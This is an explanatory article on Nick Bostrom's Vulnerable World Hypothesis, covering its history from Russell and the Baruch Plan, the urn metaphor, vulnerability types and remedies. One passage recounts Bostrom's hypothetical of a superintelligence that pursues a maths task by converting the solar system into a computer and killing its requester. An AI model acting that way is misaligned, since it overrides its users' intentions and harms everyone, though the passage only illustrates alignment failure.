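# The Vulnerable World Hypothesis and the Semi-Anarchic Default Condition

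## Before 2018: warnings that invention could outrun government

The vulnerable world hypothesis (VWH) is the claim that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world first becomes far better at policing individuals and solving problems between states. The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the idea in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He left open whether it is true, but thought it unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. People dispute the hypothesis partly because nobody knows whether such a dangerous technology can be discovered, but they disagree more about the remedy. Bostrom argued that complete protection would require real-time surveillance of everyone and a global authority that could act decisively. Either could become an instrument of tyranny.

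The worry behind the Vulnerable World Hypothesis goes back at least to the autumn of 1945, when it concerned only the atomic bomb.

### The bomb and the missing authority

On 28 November 1945, less than four months after Hiroshima, the philosopher Bertrand Russell told the House of Lords that the atomic bomb was in its infancy and would soon become much more destructive and much cheaper (Hansard, 1945). He also said that a bomb of the existing kind might be used to set off a far more violent explosion by fusing hydrogen. The United States tested such a device in 1952. Looking beyond the next few years, Russell asked whether a scientific society can go on existing or must sooner or later destroy itself.

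Russell's remedy was to abolish war, since making it rare would not be enough. He had no faith in banning the bomb by agreement alone, because a state seriously considering war would lose more by obeying the ban than by breaking it. He would not hand the bombs to the United Nations as it stood, because it could not fight a great power. He wanted an international body that could fight one and that alone held atomic weapons. Once it existed, he thought, political habits would grow up around it and keep it going. To create it, he would have quickly offered to tell the Soviet Union how to make the bomb in return for real cooperation, because the secret would be valuable for only a few years.

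Students of international relations call the condition that worried Russell *anarchy*, by which they mean the lack of an authority above states to enforce agreements between them, rather than chaos. A government that catches its neighbour breaking a disarmament treaty has no police to call, so it may prefer to keep its own weapons.

Viscount Maugham, who spoke next, agreed that only the abolition of war would be a complete answer, but feared that a catastrophe might come first. He proposed that trustees should hold a stock of bombs for reprisals against any aggressor. He also said that no measures could protect people from all possible future inventions, and that governments could deal only with the secrets they knew about. Bostrom later took up the problem of future inventions, which Maugham had set aside.

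The United States soon proposed something close to Russell's international body. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who had directed much of the country's wartime science, believed that the American and British lead would last three or four years at most. They argued that only international agreements could prevent secret research and surprise attacks. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, their ideas shaped the Acheson–Lilienthal report of March 1946, which was mainly the work of the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, and through it the official American plan. Bernard Baruch, a veteran adviser to presidents, presented the plan to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June 1946.

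In the speech, which Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946) reproduces, Baruch proposed an International Atomic Development Authority. It would own or manage every atomic activity that could endanger world security, starting with uranium and thorium, and would license and inspect the rest. Only the Authority could do research on atomic explosives, so that it would know enough to recognise cheating. Ownership would also make inspection easier, because any dangerous plant run by someone else would be illegal, and inspectors would not have to work out what it was for.

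Baruch worried that a country could make a bomb quickly by seizing a plant belonging to the Authority. This might take only twelve months, while a country starting from nothing might need several years. He therefore wanted punishment to be quick and certain, with no great power able to veto it. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had, but only once the system of control was working.

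The Soviet Union would not give up its veto. It abstained in the vote on the Baruch Plan on 31 December 1946, objecting that the plan did not prohibit the bomb, and by early 1947 the plan had effectively failed, according to the US Department of Energy's *International Control*. The veto may not have been the real obstacle. In August 1945, Stalin had begun a crash programme to build a bomb. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* quotes Andrei Gromyko, who negotiated for the Soviet side, as saying forty years later that Stalin would certainly not have abandoned the programme, and that Stalin knew Truman would not give up atomic weapons either.

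This is a *collective action problem*, in which everyone would gain if all held back, but each has a reason not to. In the textbook case, crews sharing a fishing ground would all be better off if they all fished less, but a crew that holds back alone just leaves more fish for the others, and the stock collapses. With the bomb, the motive was fear more than greed. Even a government that would prefer a world without bombs will build them if it cannot be sure that its rival is not doing the same.

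*International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) studied the years 1944 to 1951 for lessons about governing powerful technologies, and found that radical schemes for international control can win broad support. The plan's failure therefore can't be explained by a general unwillingness to consider such schemes. On the other hand, the world went without international control and was not destroyed. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949, and the two sides' arsenals grew to some 70,000 warheads at their peak, but nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since Nagasaki. Russell was also wrong, in an important way, about cost. A bomb still takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make, and Bostrom counted only nine states with nuclear weapons. He gave treaties part of the credit for that small number, but attributed the difficulty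 of making a bomb to luck.

### The case against banning inventions

In November 1945 the American, British and Canadian leaders warned, in a declaration that Baruch quoted, that new weapons or methods of warfare might threaten civilization as gravely as atomic energy did. The mathematician John von Neumann, a member of the US Atomic Energy Commission, turned that warning into a general argument in his *Fortune* essay *Can We Survive Technology?* (von Neumann, 1955). He argued that the danger came from technological power itself rather than from any one invention.

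Von Neumann began by noting that machines had made large undertakings faster since the eighteenth century, but human reactions and habits still limited the pace of most things. People therefore used the extra speed to operate over larger areas, and states and economies grew to match. That growth had absorbed the strains of progress, but by the middle of the twentieth century it was reaching the limits of the earth's size. Von Neumann called the resulting world "undersized and underorganized".

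One of von Neumann's examples was the weather. He noted that burning coal and oil might already have warmed the world by about one degree Fahrenheit. He expected people to change the climate on purpose within a few decades, for instance by spreading a thin layer of coloured matter over ice to melt it. Measures in the Arctic might then control the weather in temperate countries that had never agreed to them. Economists call this an *externality*, a cost or benefit that falls on people outside the decision. A factory owner who burns coal keeps the profit while the whole world shares the warming, so the owner has no financial reason to stop.

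Von Neumann thought governments could not simply forbid the dangerous techniques. He argued that useful and harmful techniques are so closely related that attempts to separate military science from open science succeed for perhaps five years, and a ban would have to last far longer. Because of this overlap, a state that secretly continued the work would gain a military advantage, so the ban would have to be enforced everywhere. But an authority strong enough to do that could exist only in a world that had already settled its international problems, so it cannot be the means of settling them. Anyone who proposes global governance as the cure, including Bostrom, has to answer this last objection.

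Von Neumann would have preferred to eliminate war, but he doubted that the revulsion against it in 1955 would last, because the revulsion after the First World War had faded within twenty years. The alternative was "a long sequence of small, correct decisions", and he thought it unreasonable to ask for a complete recipe in advance. Some of his forecasts were badly off. He suggested that energy might be free within a few decades, and he forecast control of the climate, which no government has today. His argument about bans does not depend on either forecast.

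Bill Joy, the co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, took the opposite view. His essay "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" appeared in *Wired* in April 2000 and caused a stir. In a reply that July, Karin (2000), the head of an American supercomputing partnership, described Joy's fear that genetics, robotics and nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of atoms and molecules) might leave humanity with no future. Joy proposed relinquishment, meaning that people should give up developing the technologies that are too dangerous.

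Discussions with Joy and others helped Bostrom (2002) with *Existential Risks*, but Bostrom doubted that a ban would hold, because advanced nanotechnology would need no rare isotopes or large, easily spotted factories. He argued that a ban could hardly be enforced completely in a world "with lots of autonomous powers and relatively limited surveillance", and that a single breach might be fatal if machines could copy themselves in the wild. He proposed influencing the order in which technologies arrive, which he called *differential technological development*. Governments and funders would slow dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones, so that vaccines and sensors, for example, would be ready before anyone could make the weapons they guard against.

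Bostrom also listed surveillance among the technologies worth promoting, provided citizens could watch the agencies that watched them. If a state refused to join in regulating a technology that could kill everyone, he held that the others might have to use force, even pre-emptively against a country that had attacked nobody. He was thus already willing to accept harsh measures seventeen years before the VWH, which drew much criticism for the same willingness.

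### Extinction, superintelligence and a single decision-maker

The 2002 paper also supplied the idea of an *existential catastrophe*, an event that wipes out Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically reduces its potential. An engineered virus that killed every human being would qualify, but a world war fought with conventional weapons would not, because the survivors could eventually recover. Bostrom thought it misguided to put the chance of an existential disaster below 25%, though this figure was a subjective opinion and not the result of a calculation. He also argued that humanity cannot learn to manage such risks by trial and error, and that reducing them benefits everybody, whoever pays for it. This creates the same problem the fishing crews faced, because each country is tempted to leave the expense to the others.

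One of his scenarios comes very close to the later hypothesis. In it, a leading laboratory builds a machine that can assemble almost any structure atom by atom. Most of the research is already published, so other laboratories will soon have one too. Destructive self-copying robots also turn out to be much easier to design than a defence against them. The technology then spreads to hostile states, to hate groups, and perhaps eventually to "lone psychopaths", one of whom uses it. Russell's remedy would not help much here, because the disaster does not require a war.

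In the same paper, Bostrom described superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds the best human performance in nearly every field, as both a threat and a possible rescue. A program that beats every grandmaster at chess but can do nothing else would not qualify, while one that also outdid the best scientists, lawyers and generals at their own work would. Bostrom wanted superintelligence to arrive before advanced nanotechnology because it could advise on policy and shorten the time between the first dangerous replicators and a working defence.

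That hope depends on what is now called *alignment*, which means making an AI system pursue the goals its developers or users intend. Bostrom's example of failure was a superintelligence asked to solve a mathematical problem. Because the instruction leaves out nearly everything the person cares about, the machine carries it out by turning all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculating device, killing the person who asked.

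In an appendix to the 2002 paper, Bostrom gave a general name, *singleton*, to the kind of authority that Russell had found missing, and he developed the idea in *What is a Singleton?* (2006). A singleton is a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top that can fend off any threat to its supremacy and control the main features of its domain. Bostrom's examples include a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, a friendly superintelligence, and a moral code that everyone adopts and enforces. Any of these could solve global coordination problems, including dangerous arms races.

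Bostrom acknowledged the drawback of a singleton. When a single state goes bad, its rivals may overtake it, its people may leave, and other countries remain as examples of something better. None of this is possible under a bad singleton, which might last forever with good enough surveillance. Bostrom still thought it more likely than not that a singleton will eventually form, because human societies have grown from bands to chiefdoms to states and now to international bodies. This is thin evidence, because a long run of mergers does not show that the last one will happen, and governments did not agree to even the partial merger proposed in the Baruch Plan.

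By 2006, most of the ideas behind the hypothesis were in print. An entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, describes Russell's speech as arguably an early expression of the hypothesis, but notes that nobody had defined it precisely or analysed it rigorously before Bostrom's 2019 paper. Russell tied his warning to one weapon and von Neumann tied his to progress in general, but neither specified how much destruction would count, how likely it had to be, or how much government would have to improve to prevent it. These omissions made their claims hard to dispute or test.

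Nobody had also classified the ways a technology could cause the disaster. Bostrom's 2002 categories sorted disasters by how they end. "Bangs" were sudden extinctions, for example, and "crunches" left people alive but permanently short of their potential. A virus that one fanatic could make at home and a weapon that rewards whichever state strikes first might both end in a bang and so fall into the same category, even though the first calls for some way of stopping individuals and the second for an agreement that rival governments can trust.

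## 2018–2019: the hypothesis and its four kinds of vulnerability

Bostrom circulated a working paper on the vulnerable world hypothesis in 2018 and published the final version in the journal *Global Policy* in November 2019. This time he sorted disasters by how they come about, and specified how much destruction counts and which parts of the world order would have to change.

Bostrom compared research to pulling balls out of a large urn, where each ball is a possible idea, discovery or invention. Most of the balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial), and the rest have been shades of grey (moderately harmful, or good and bad at once). He counted nuclear weapons among the grey ones. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Nobody has drawn one yet, which he attributed to luck rather than careful policy. People can't put a ball back, because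 they can't uninvent things.

A black ball is a technology that ruins the society that invents it. The inventions that destroyed societies in the past came from elsewhere, as when European ships and weapons ruined many indigenous peoples of the Americas and Australia. Bostrom used "technology" broadly, so a black ball could also be an ideology or a way of organising people.

In the simple urn metaphor, the colour of each ball is a complete surprise, but researchers often have some idea of what they will find. Bostrom suggested several refinements. The balls could have textures that hint at their colour, and elastic bands could join some of them, so that pulling out one drags others along. The urn would be long and narrow, because some inventions can come only after others. He also replaced the single hand with a crowd of prospectors, all grabbing for gold, glory and citations. This last change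 matters most to his argument, because no one in the crowd can make the others stop.

In *How civilization could destroy itself*, a 2019 interview with Chris Anderson of the TED conferences, Bostrom also faced the objection that the urn makes the future look settled, as if a black ball were either in it or not. He replied that if people keep inventing, they will eventually draw every ball. But a technology only makes certain actions possible, and people still choose what to do with it, so his argument needs some assumptions about how they would choose. He tried to keep these assumptions weak.

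### If nuclear weapons had been easy to make

In September 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard read that Ernest Rutherford had dismissed the idea of getting useful energy from nuclear reactions as "moonshine". Annoyed, Szilard went for a walk and thought of the nuclear chain reaction, in which each reaction releases particles that set off more. In a thought experiment he called "easy nukes", Bostrom asked what would have happened if a bomb had needed only a battery, a piece of metal and some glass, rather than plutonium or enriched uranium.

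Physicists now know that such a bomb is impossible. Anderson suggested that they could have known this earlier, because life would never have had the stable conditions it needs on a planet where nuclear explosions were that easy. Bostrom answered that some things are easy to do on purpose but never happen by chance. A stack of ten blocks, for example, is easy to build but never found in nature. The long survival of life therefore gives little assurance about arrangements that only an inventor would put together, and Szilard had no way to tell in 1933 whether such a bomb was possible.

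In the imagined history, Szilard first tries to keep his discovery secret. Other physicists will soon have the same idea, so he must persuade them not to publish. Few will listen unless he explains why, but explaining teaches more people how to make the bomb. As physics advances, the discovery that took a genius in 1933 comes within reach of any inventive student.

The real Szilard tried something similar. Weart, in *Scientists with a secret* (1976), pieced the story together from private papers and interviews. When Szilard asked Enrico Fermi in early 1939 to keep work on nuclear fission secret, Fermi said "Nuts!" By mid-March both men had helped show that a splitting uranium nucleus releases neutrons, which a chain reaction requires. Fermi believed that publication was basic to scientific morality, but he accepted the majority's decision and asked the journal to hold back their papers. Leading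 British physicists agreed to support the plan.

None of these people wanted Hitler to have a bomb, but Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris, which had already published the news about neutrons, had several reasons for not joining the pact against publishing. Joliot believed in an international fellowship of scientists. The group might lose credit and research money if others published first. It also found it hard to believe that everyone would keep to a pact that, as far as it knew, two refugees were promoting. Copies of the papers would probably reach Germany anyway.

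Physicists eventually censored themselves fairly completely, though Weart found that this took more than a year. By the spring of 1940 they were withholding some of the most important steps, including the discovery that a reactor can make plutonium. This shows that scientists can sometimes keep a secret, but only a government able to build enormous plants could have used those secrets. In Bostrom's imagined history, anyone with a battery could use a leaked one.

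Szilard next turns to the government, as he and Albert Einstein did in reality when they wrote to President Roosevelt. The real government eventually built the bomb, but Bostrom supposes that it instead tries to ban nuclear physics outside a few guarded laboratories. It would have to close university physics departments and defend the ban in court without explaining its purpose, because an explanation would create an *information hazard*, a risk that comes from spreading true information. The dismissed physicists would wonder what was so dangerous. Some would work it out, and some of those would tell their colleagues to show that they knew. Spies and careless employees would leak the secret from the guarded laboratories, and scientists in other countries would discover it independently.

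The guess about excluded physicists has some support from history. Wellerstein (2012), in *A tale of openness and secrecy*, described nine scientists at the University of Pennsylvania who had worked on radar during the war and had no part in the bomb project. In autumn 1945 they set out to learn how the bomb worked, using pre-war papers and a government history released three days after the bombing of Nagasaki. They arrived at *implosion*, which means squeezing the bomb's core inwards until it explodes. The Nagasaki bomb used this design, and the government kept it secret until 1951.

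One official accused the nine of having seen secret reports. The director of the Los Alamos laboratory also saw that he could not ask for precise cuts to their book without revealing what was secret. The scientists eventually agreed to leave out the passage on bomb design. The nine had the advantage of knowing that a bomb was possible, but a sudden ban on nuclear physics would have given Szilard's colleagues a strong hint of this too.

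Somebody might also publish the secret on principle, out of a belief that the ban was useless or that secret government was the greater danger. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, had already explained why this becomes more likely as more people learn a secret. Suppose that *N* people could each publish it, that publication would do more harm than good, and that all of them care only about the common good. Each person estimates the value of publishing, with some random error, and publishes if the estimate comes out positive. It takes only one person who is badly mistaken. If *p* is the chance that any one person makes that mistake, then the chance that at least one of them does is

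1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

In one of their examples, the true value of acting is −1 and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, which makes *p* about 16%. With four people, the chance that somebody acts is about 50%. By the same formula, it is 82% for ten people and 97% for twenty. Bostrom and colleagues called this the *unilateralist's curse*. It can occur even when nobody is selfish or generally biased towards action, because the most optimistic person decides for everyone.

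The formula assumes that people make their mistakes independently. Physicists who read the same journals and talk to one another will tend to be wrong together, so the real risk probably grows more slowly. People who know about the curse can also correct for it by acting only when the case looks unusually strong. In another example, the best policy for four people is to act only if the estimate is above 1 rather than above zero. This works if all four follow it, but a government trying to keep a secret has no way to make sure that everyone follows such a policy.

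One of their historical cases concerned the hydrogen bomb. In the late 1970s probably only four governments knew how it worked, and all four had kept it secret. Staff at the American magazine *The Progressive* worked out the mechanism and published it, despite a legal challenge from the Department of Energy, because they thought secrecy allowed a small elite to control nuclear policy. Bostrom and colleagues thought it was perhaps too early to say whether the magazine had been wrong, but the case shows that one dissenter can undo everyone else's restraint.

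Once the secret is out, the imagined government can only try to control the materials. It can't remove metal from a modern economy. It could ban glass and seize windowpanes, but broken pieces would litter the landscape for years, and some people would hide batteries before the police could seize them. Bostrom thought the political will for these measures would probably appear only after bombs had destroyed a few cities. By then, extortionists, nihilists and people who merely wanted to see what would happen would be destroying more. The survivors would leave the cities and live without electricity or glass, under constant surveillance, and the authorities might execute people on the spot for having the wrong materials.

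That was his optimistic version. In the pessimistic one, order breaks down and factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until nobody can build a bomb. People would still remember how to build one, so the danger would return as soon as they could again make sheet glass and generate electricity.

The "easy nukes" story shows that the usual ways of controlling a dangerous weapon depend on physical facts that nobody chose. Inspectors can watch uranium plants, for example, because making a bomb takes uranium or plutonium and a great deal of equipment. The story does not show that any future technology will resemble easy nukes, since Bostrom stipulated that the bomb was easy to make.

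### What the hypothesis claims

Bostrom's informal version of the hypothesis is that the urn contains at least one black ball. His exact version is that if technological development continues, the world will at some point acquire a set of capabilities that make the devastation of civilization "extremely likely", unless civilization has by then "sufficiently" left the semi-anarchic default condition.

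The hypothesis does not specify a date or a technology. It refers to a set of capabilities, so several inventions that are harmless separately might be dangerous in combination. The word "sufficiently" leaves open how much the world would have to change, because that depends on the danger. A weapon that only three governments could build might require a treaty among them, while one that anybody could build would require much more. This flexibility also makes the hypothesis hard to test. If the world strengthened its institutions a little and then survived, nobody could easily tell whether it had changed just enough or had never been vulnerable.

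The semi-anarchic default condition has three features, and the first is a limited capacity for *preventive policing*. States cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for an individual or small group to do something illegal. Bostrom was thinking mainly of acts that more than 99% of the population strongly oppose, such as murder, which still happens even though every well-run state forbids it. Societies survive with police doing most of their work after a murder because one murderer kills few people, but this approach would not work if one murderer could kill everyone in a city.

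The world also has a limited capacity for *global governance*, meaning it has no reliable way to solve coordination problems between states, especially where national security is at stake. It sometimes solves them, as when governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. But governments have not managed to get rid of nuclear weapons, although both sides in the Cold War accepted that the danger was real.

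The last feature is the diversity of human motives. Many people and governments act largely out of self-interest, for money, power, status or convenience. A few, whom Bostrom called the *apocalyptic residual*, would do things that destroy civilization even if they suffered greatly themselves. The residual is dangerous when destruction is easy, while ordinary self-interested actors become a danger when they stand to gain from doing destructive things.

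Bostrom's condition includes the international anarchy that troubled Russell and adds a second kind, inside each country. He wrote of anarchy "at the bottom" as well as "at the top", because even a highly capable state cannot perfectly control its residents. He called the condition "semi-anarchic" because he treated anarchy as a matter of degree. A single world government with ordinary police would end international anarchy but still leave the world exposed to "easy nukes".

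Bostrom defined *civilizational devastation* as any event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's people, or a fall in world GDP of more than 50% that lasts longer than a decade. In 2019, 15% of the world's 7.7 billion people was about 1.16 billion. As a share of population, that is more than double the combined death toll of both world wars and the Spanish flu. The economic threshold is also far outside historical experience. In the Great Depression, world GDP fell by an estimated 15% or less and mostly recovered within a few years.

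Bostrom set the threshold for devastation below human extinction, though he also defined a separate version of the hypothesis for existential catastrophes. He chose the lower threshold because he wanted to know when the danger would be bad enough to outweigh reasonable objections to drastic remedies. People who distrust government surveillance would presumably still accept much more of it if nothing else could prevent the occasional destruction of whole regions. Someone who values national independence might likewise prefer a world government to a nuclear holocaust.

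A lower threshold makes the hypothesis more likely to be true, because more disasters qualify, but it weakens the case for extreme measures, because humanity could recover from the disasters that only just qualify. Bostrom acknowledged in the interview that the probability depends on where the threshold is set. A reader can therefore accept the hypothesis at the 15% threshold without accepting it for extinction.

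Bostrom did not claim that the hypothesis is true. When Anderson asked whether humanity lives in a vulnerable world, Bostrom said "It's hard to say." He added that the urn may also contain golden balls, which would protect people against black ones, and that he did not know which would come out first. He described himself as a "frightened optimist".

The hypothesis concerns what would happen by default, so it does not predict that civilization is doomed. Bostrom used *stabilization* to mean changing the default enough to prevent the catastrophe. A vulnerability can also close without that change. In the "easy nukes" scenario, it would open when someone discovered how to make nuclear bombs easily, and close when people could afford to prevent the explosions from doing unacceptable damage or when nobody could make the bombs any more. If no such defence is possible and people keep the ability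 to make the bombs, the world stays vulnerable permanently.

### Type-1: when a few people can destroy a great deal

"Easy nukes" is the model for Bostrom's *Type-1 vulnerability*. In this kind of vulnerability, a technology is so destructive and so easy to use that, in the semi-anarchic default condition, the apocalyptic residual makes civilizational devastation extremely likely.

A weapon that is harder to make can still leave the world vulnerable if it is more destructive. If anybody could build a portable hydrogen bomb at the kitchen sink in an afternoon, the world would certainly be vulnerable. Bostrom then imagined that five semi-skilled people needed a year to build a bulky bomb with the force of only a few thousand tons of TNT. Terrorism would become much more dangerous, but most cities would probably escape, so the world might not count as vulnerable. In his last case, which he called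 "moderately easy bio-doom", the same five people could spend the year making a germ that could kill billions after a single release. That world does count as vulnerable, because only one group would have to succeed, and he thought that civilization would probably fall within a few years. Both Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese sect that attacked the Tokyo subway with nerve gas in 1995, and Al-Qaeda had tried to obtain biological and nuclear weapons.

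In the case of the bomb, no single attacker could devastate civilization, because one person would find it very hard to build hundreds of bombs and carry them to hundreds of cities without getting caught. But hundreds of people could each destroy one city without planning it together or even knowing of each other. Bostrom thought the existence of that many attackers almost followed from the law of large numbers. If any randomly chosen person has some small chance of wanting to destroy a city, a population of billions will contain many who do. Their reasons might be hatred, revenge, extortion, delusion or curiosity, and the idea would occur to more people once the first attack had been in the news.

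A rough calculation shows how few people it would take to reach the 15% threshold. Bostrom thought it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the part of the residual that no punishment can deter. If the figure is exactly one in a million, a world of 7.7 billion people contains 7,700 of them. Suppose, for illustration, that each attack kills a million people. The threshold is 1.155 billion deaths, so 1,155 attacks would reach it. Fewer than one in six of the 7,700 would have to succeed.

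The result depends heavily on the assumed number of deaths:

| Assumed deaths per attack | Attacks needed to kill 15% of 7.7 billion people | Share of the 7,700 who would have to succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1,155 | 15% |
| 10 million | 116 | 1.5% |
| 100 million | 12 | 0.16% |
| 1 billion | 2 | 0.03% |

Bostrom suggested that if a new technology let an average person easily kill at least a million people, each figure in the left-hand column and the death of everyone alive might all be about equally likely. Over most of that range, a few dozen successful attackers or fewer would be enough to devastate civilization, so it would matter little whether the apocalyptic residual numbered 7,700 people or 2,000.

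The top row is the weakest. The world has only several hundred cities with more than a million inhabitants, and people would flee them after the first attacks, so bombers would run short of targets where one bomb could kill a million. Many of the 7,700 would also be too young, too ill or too disorganised to build anything. But the attacks might reach the economic threshold much sooner than the death threshold, since losing a few hundred large cities could well halve the world's output for a decade. "Easy nukes" would therefore probably still qualify, but germs fit the definition much better because they spread without further help from the attacker.

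### Type-2a: when a few powerful actors have reason to attack

A technology can also be dangerous when only governments can use it. In a *Type-2a vulnerability*, powerful actors can devastate civilization and, in the semi-anarchic default condition, have incentives to do so. Bostrom's example was a "safe first strike".

Bostrom began with how the Cold War actually went. By the mid-1960s each superpower had a reasonably secure *second-strike capability*, meaning that it could still destroy its attacker after a surprise attack. Missile submarines were especially useful for this because strategists thought it practically impossible to find and sink them all at once. For a time the United States also kept nuclear bombers constantly in the air, but this was expensive and made accidents more likely. Missiles in hardened silos could survive an attack if there were enough of them, but that many missiles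 might also be able to destroy the other side's weapons first, which made a crisis more dangerous.

Bostrom then imagined a world in which submarines were easy to track, one nuclear explosion could destroy other weapons over a much wider area, and nobody could detect a missile launch in time to respond. Whichever side struck first would come through fairly well, and the other would be destroyed.

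Suppose, for illustration, that a country loses 100 if it suffers a first strike and 5, through fallout and lost trade, if it launches one. If its government waits, its expected loss is 100 times the chance that the rival attacks, so a government that cared only about its own losses would attack once it put that chance above 5%. Each government knows that the other can make the same calculation, which gives both grounds to raise their estimates, and fear can lead them to war even if both would prefer peace. If both have a secure second strike, the attacker also loses 100, so waiting is never the worse choice.

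The real world may have been closer to this than people thought. Bostrom quoted a former commander of the US Pacific Fleet as saying that, for part of the Cold War, the United States knew exactly where the Soviet missile submarines were. Experts still disagree about how likely nuclear war was. One estimate based on near misses put the chance of avoiding a nuclear war between the superpowers below 50%, while the political scientists Kenneth Waltz and John Mueller held that the risk had always been very low. Bostrom's argument does not depend on who is right, because different physics could have made war more likely in either case.

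Fear is only one possible incentive. Many scholars think conquest has become less profitable in modern economies and that this has helped keep the peace. A technology that made land or raw materials much more valuable could reverse the trend and give governments a reason besides safety to launch a nuclear attack. Bostrom thought future dangers of this type might come from biological weapons, swarms of killer drones or artificial intelligence, among other things.

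### Type-2b: when small harms add up

In a *Type-2b vulnerability*, a great many actors each have an incentive to do slight damage, and together they devastate civilization, though none of them could do so alone. Bostrom called his example "worse global warming". Forecasts at the time commonly put warming by 2100 at 3°C to 4.5°C if governments took no significant action. He imagined that the climate was several times more sensitive to greenhouse gases, so that the same emissions would bring 15°C or 20°C. Fossil fuels might also have been more plentiful and clean energy harder to develop. Worst of all, the gases might have built up for decades with little visible effect before temperatures shot up.

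Anderson doubted that people would have let this happen, since such a large and visible threat would have forced them to act. Bostrom replied, "I wouldn't bet on it." The disagreement is partly about timing, because Anderson's confidence is much easier to share if the warming would have been quick and obvious than if the damage would have appeared only after the gases were already in the air.

Bostrom himself also raised a scientific difficulty with the example. Carbon dioxide levels in the Cambrian period, some 500 million years ago, were about ten times what they are now. If the climate had been so sensitive, complex life might never have evolved. He therefore suggested a substance that hardly occurs in nature. Chlorofluorocarbons, the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, are also powerful greenhouse gases. If industry had needed far more of them, and if their effect on the climate had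 been large but slow to appear, people could not have learned of the danger from the earth's history.

Bostrom also considered a general case, in which almost anyone can do something that saves them a small fraction of a year's income but devastates civilization if half the world's people do it. He guessed that a saving of less than 1% might be enough for half of them to give in, and noted how little most people give to global charity. He allowed that people might sacrifice more to avoid causing harm than to do good. Each person's choice looks harmless, because one more or one fewer polluter makes no noticeable difference.

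Both Type-2 vulnerabilities therefore depend on temptations that sway nearly all ordinary people and governments. If only one person in a million chose to drive, cars would not warm the planet, and if only one government in a million would ever launch a first strike, a handful of nuclear powers would not be very alarming. A Type-1 vulnerability, by contrast, could let a few people destroy civilization even if nearly everyone else behaved well.

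### Type-0: when nobody sees the danger

The remaining type is an accident. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller worried that a nuclear explosion might be hot enough to start a fusion reaction in the air or the sea that would spread around the world. Robert Oppenheimer, who would later lead the laboratory that designed the bomb, ordered calculations, which indicated this would not happen. The first nuclear test, in July 1945, confirmed the result. Yet a 1946 report on the question still called further work "highly desirable".

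Before the Castle Bravo test of a hydrogen bomb in 1954, American scientists predicted an explosion equal to 6 million tons of TNT, with a range of 4 to 8 million. They assumed that only one of the two kinds of lithium in the bomb would contribute, but the other contributed even more. The explosion reached 15 million tons, about a thousand times the size of the Hiroshima bomb, and fallout poisoned people on nearby islands and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. In a scenario he called "Castle Bravissimo", Bostrom imagined that a nuclear explosion really could set the air on fire and that scientists had missed this, just as they later misjudged the lithium. Life on earth would then have ended in 1945.

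Bostrom defined a *Type-0 vulnerability* as a technology that carries a hidden risk and, by default, causes unintended devastation when discovered. One can think of it as the extreme case of a Type-1 vulnerability, in which no malicious people are needed.

"Castle Bravissimo" is an imperfect example, however. Suppose the calculations had shown a 1% chance of destroying all life, and settling the matter would have taken another ten years of study. The Americans would presumably have wanted everybody to wait. But they could not make Germany wait, and they might have feared that Hitler would accept a 1% risk, so they could have gone ahead themselves. A government that runs the test gains the bomb while everyone on earth shares the danger, which makes the danger a *risk externality*.

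In that scenario, nobody wants a disaster, but it would not be a simple accident, because rivals knowingly take a risk that they would refuse if they could coordinate. This resembles a Type-2a vulnerability, except that the harm is only probable, and Bostrom noted that a race to build superintelligence could take the same form. He therefore reserved Type-0 for cases of bad luck, in which the people in charge would go ahead even if they could coordinate, because they mistakenly believed that the benefits outweighed the harms.

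His cleaner example was "surprising strangelets", in which a physics experiment produces a particle of *strange matter*, a hypothetical form of matter that converts ordinary matter into more of itself, and the process consumes the planet. Physicists have studied the risk and found it negligible. Bostrom accepted their analysis but pointed out that it might contain a mistake, as the one for Castle Bravo did.

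Suppose physicists calculate a risk of one in a billion, but one such calculation in a thousand is badly wrong, and in those cases the true risk is one in a thousand. The overall risk is then about one in a million, a thousand times the calculated figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of error. More careful work on strange matter would hardly reduce the overall risk unless it also made a mistake in the calculation less likely.

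Even in this case, incentives may play a part as well as bad luck. Bostrom noted that officials who fund particle accelerators may care more about scientific curiosity and less about safety than the taxpayers whose money they spend. Countries also compete for prestige in physics, so each may build a machine that they would have delayed if they had decided together.

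## 2019: from vulnerability to policing and global governance

In the vulnerable world hypothesis, devastation depends on technology continuing to develop and the semi-anarchic default condition persisting, so people could avoid it by ending either one. Restricting technology would end the first, while better policing, better global governance or a change in human motives might end the second. Bostrom considered these four options in the second half of his paper and concluded that only policing and global governance, used together, could protect against most of the black balls that might come out of the urn.

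The argument has eight steps:

1. It would be unreasonable to be confident that the hypothesis is false.
2. If it is true, people can prevent devastation only by restricting technology, changing human motives, policing preventively or governing globally.
3. Nobody could stop technological development altogether, and success would itself be a catastrophe. Slowing the most dangerous inventions buys time but does not remove a lasting vulnerability.
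4. Changing motives would give only partial protection, unless someone re-engineered human nature all over the world.
5. Narrower measures, such as secrecy and control of materials, each fail against some kinds of vulnerability.
6. A general ability to stabilize the world therefore requires both extremely effective preventive policing and strong global governance.
7. Governments may have to build these capacities before they can see the danger.
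8. There is therefore a reason to strengthen both, though other considerations might outweigh it.

The word "general" is important in the sixth step, because someone worried only about engineered germs might need much less. Bostrom himself thought it might be prudent to start with partial measures, such as closer oversight of biotechnology.

### Stopping or slowing technology

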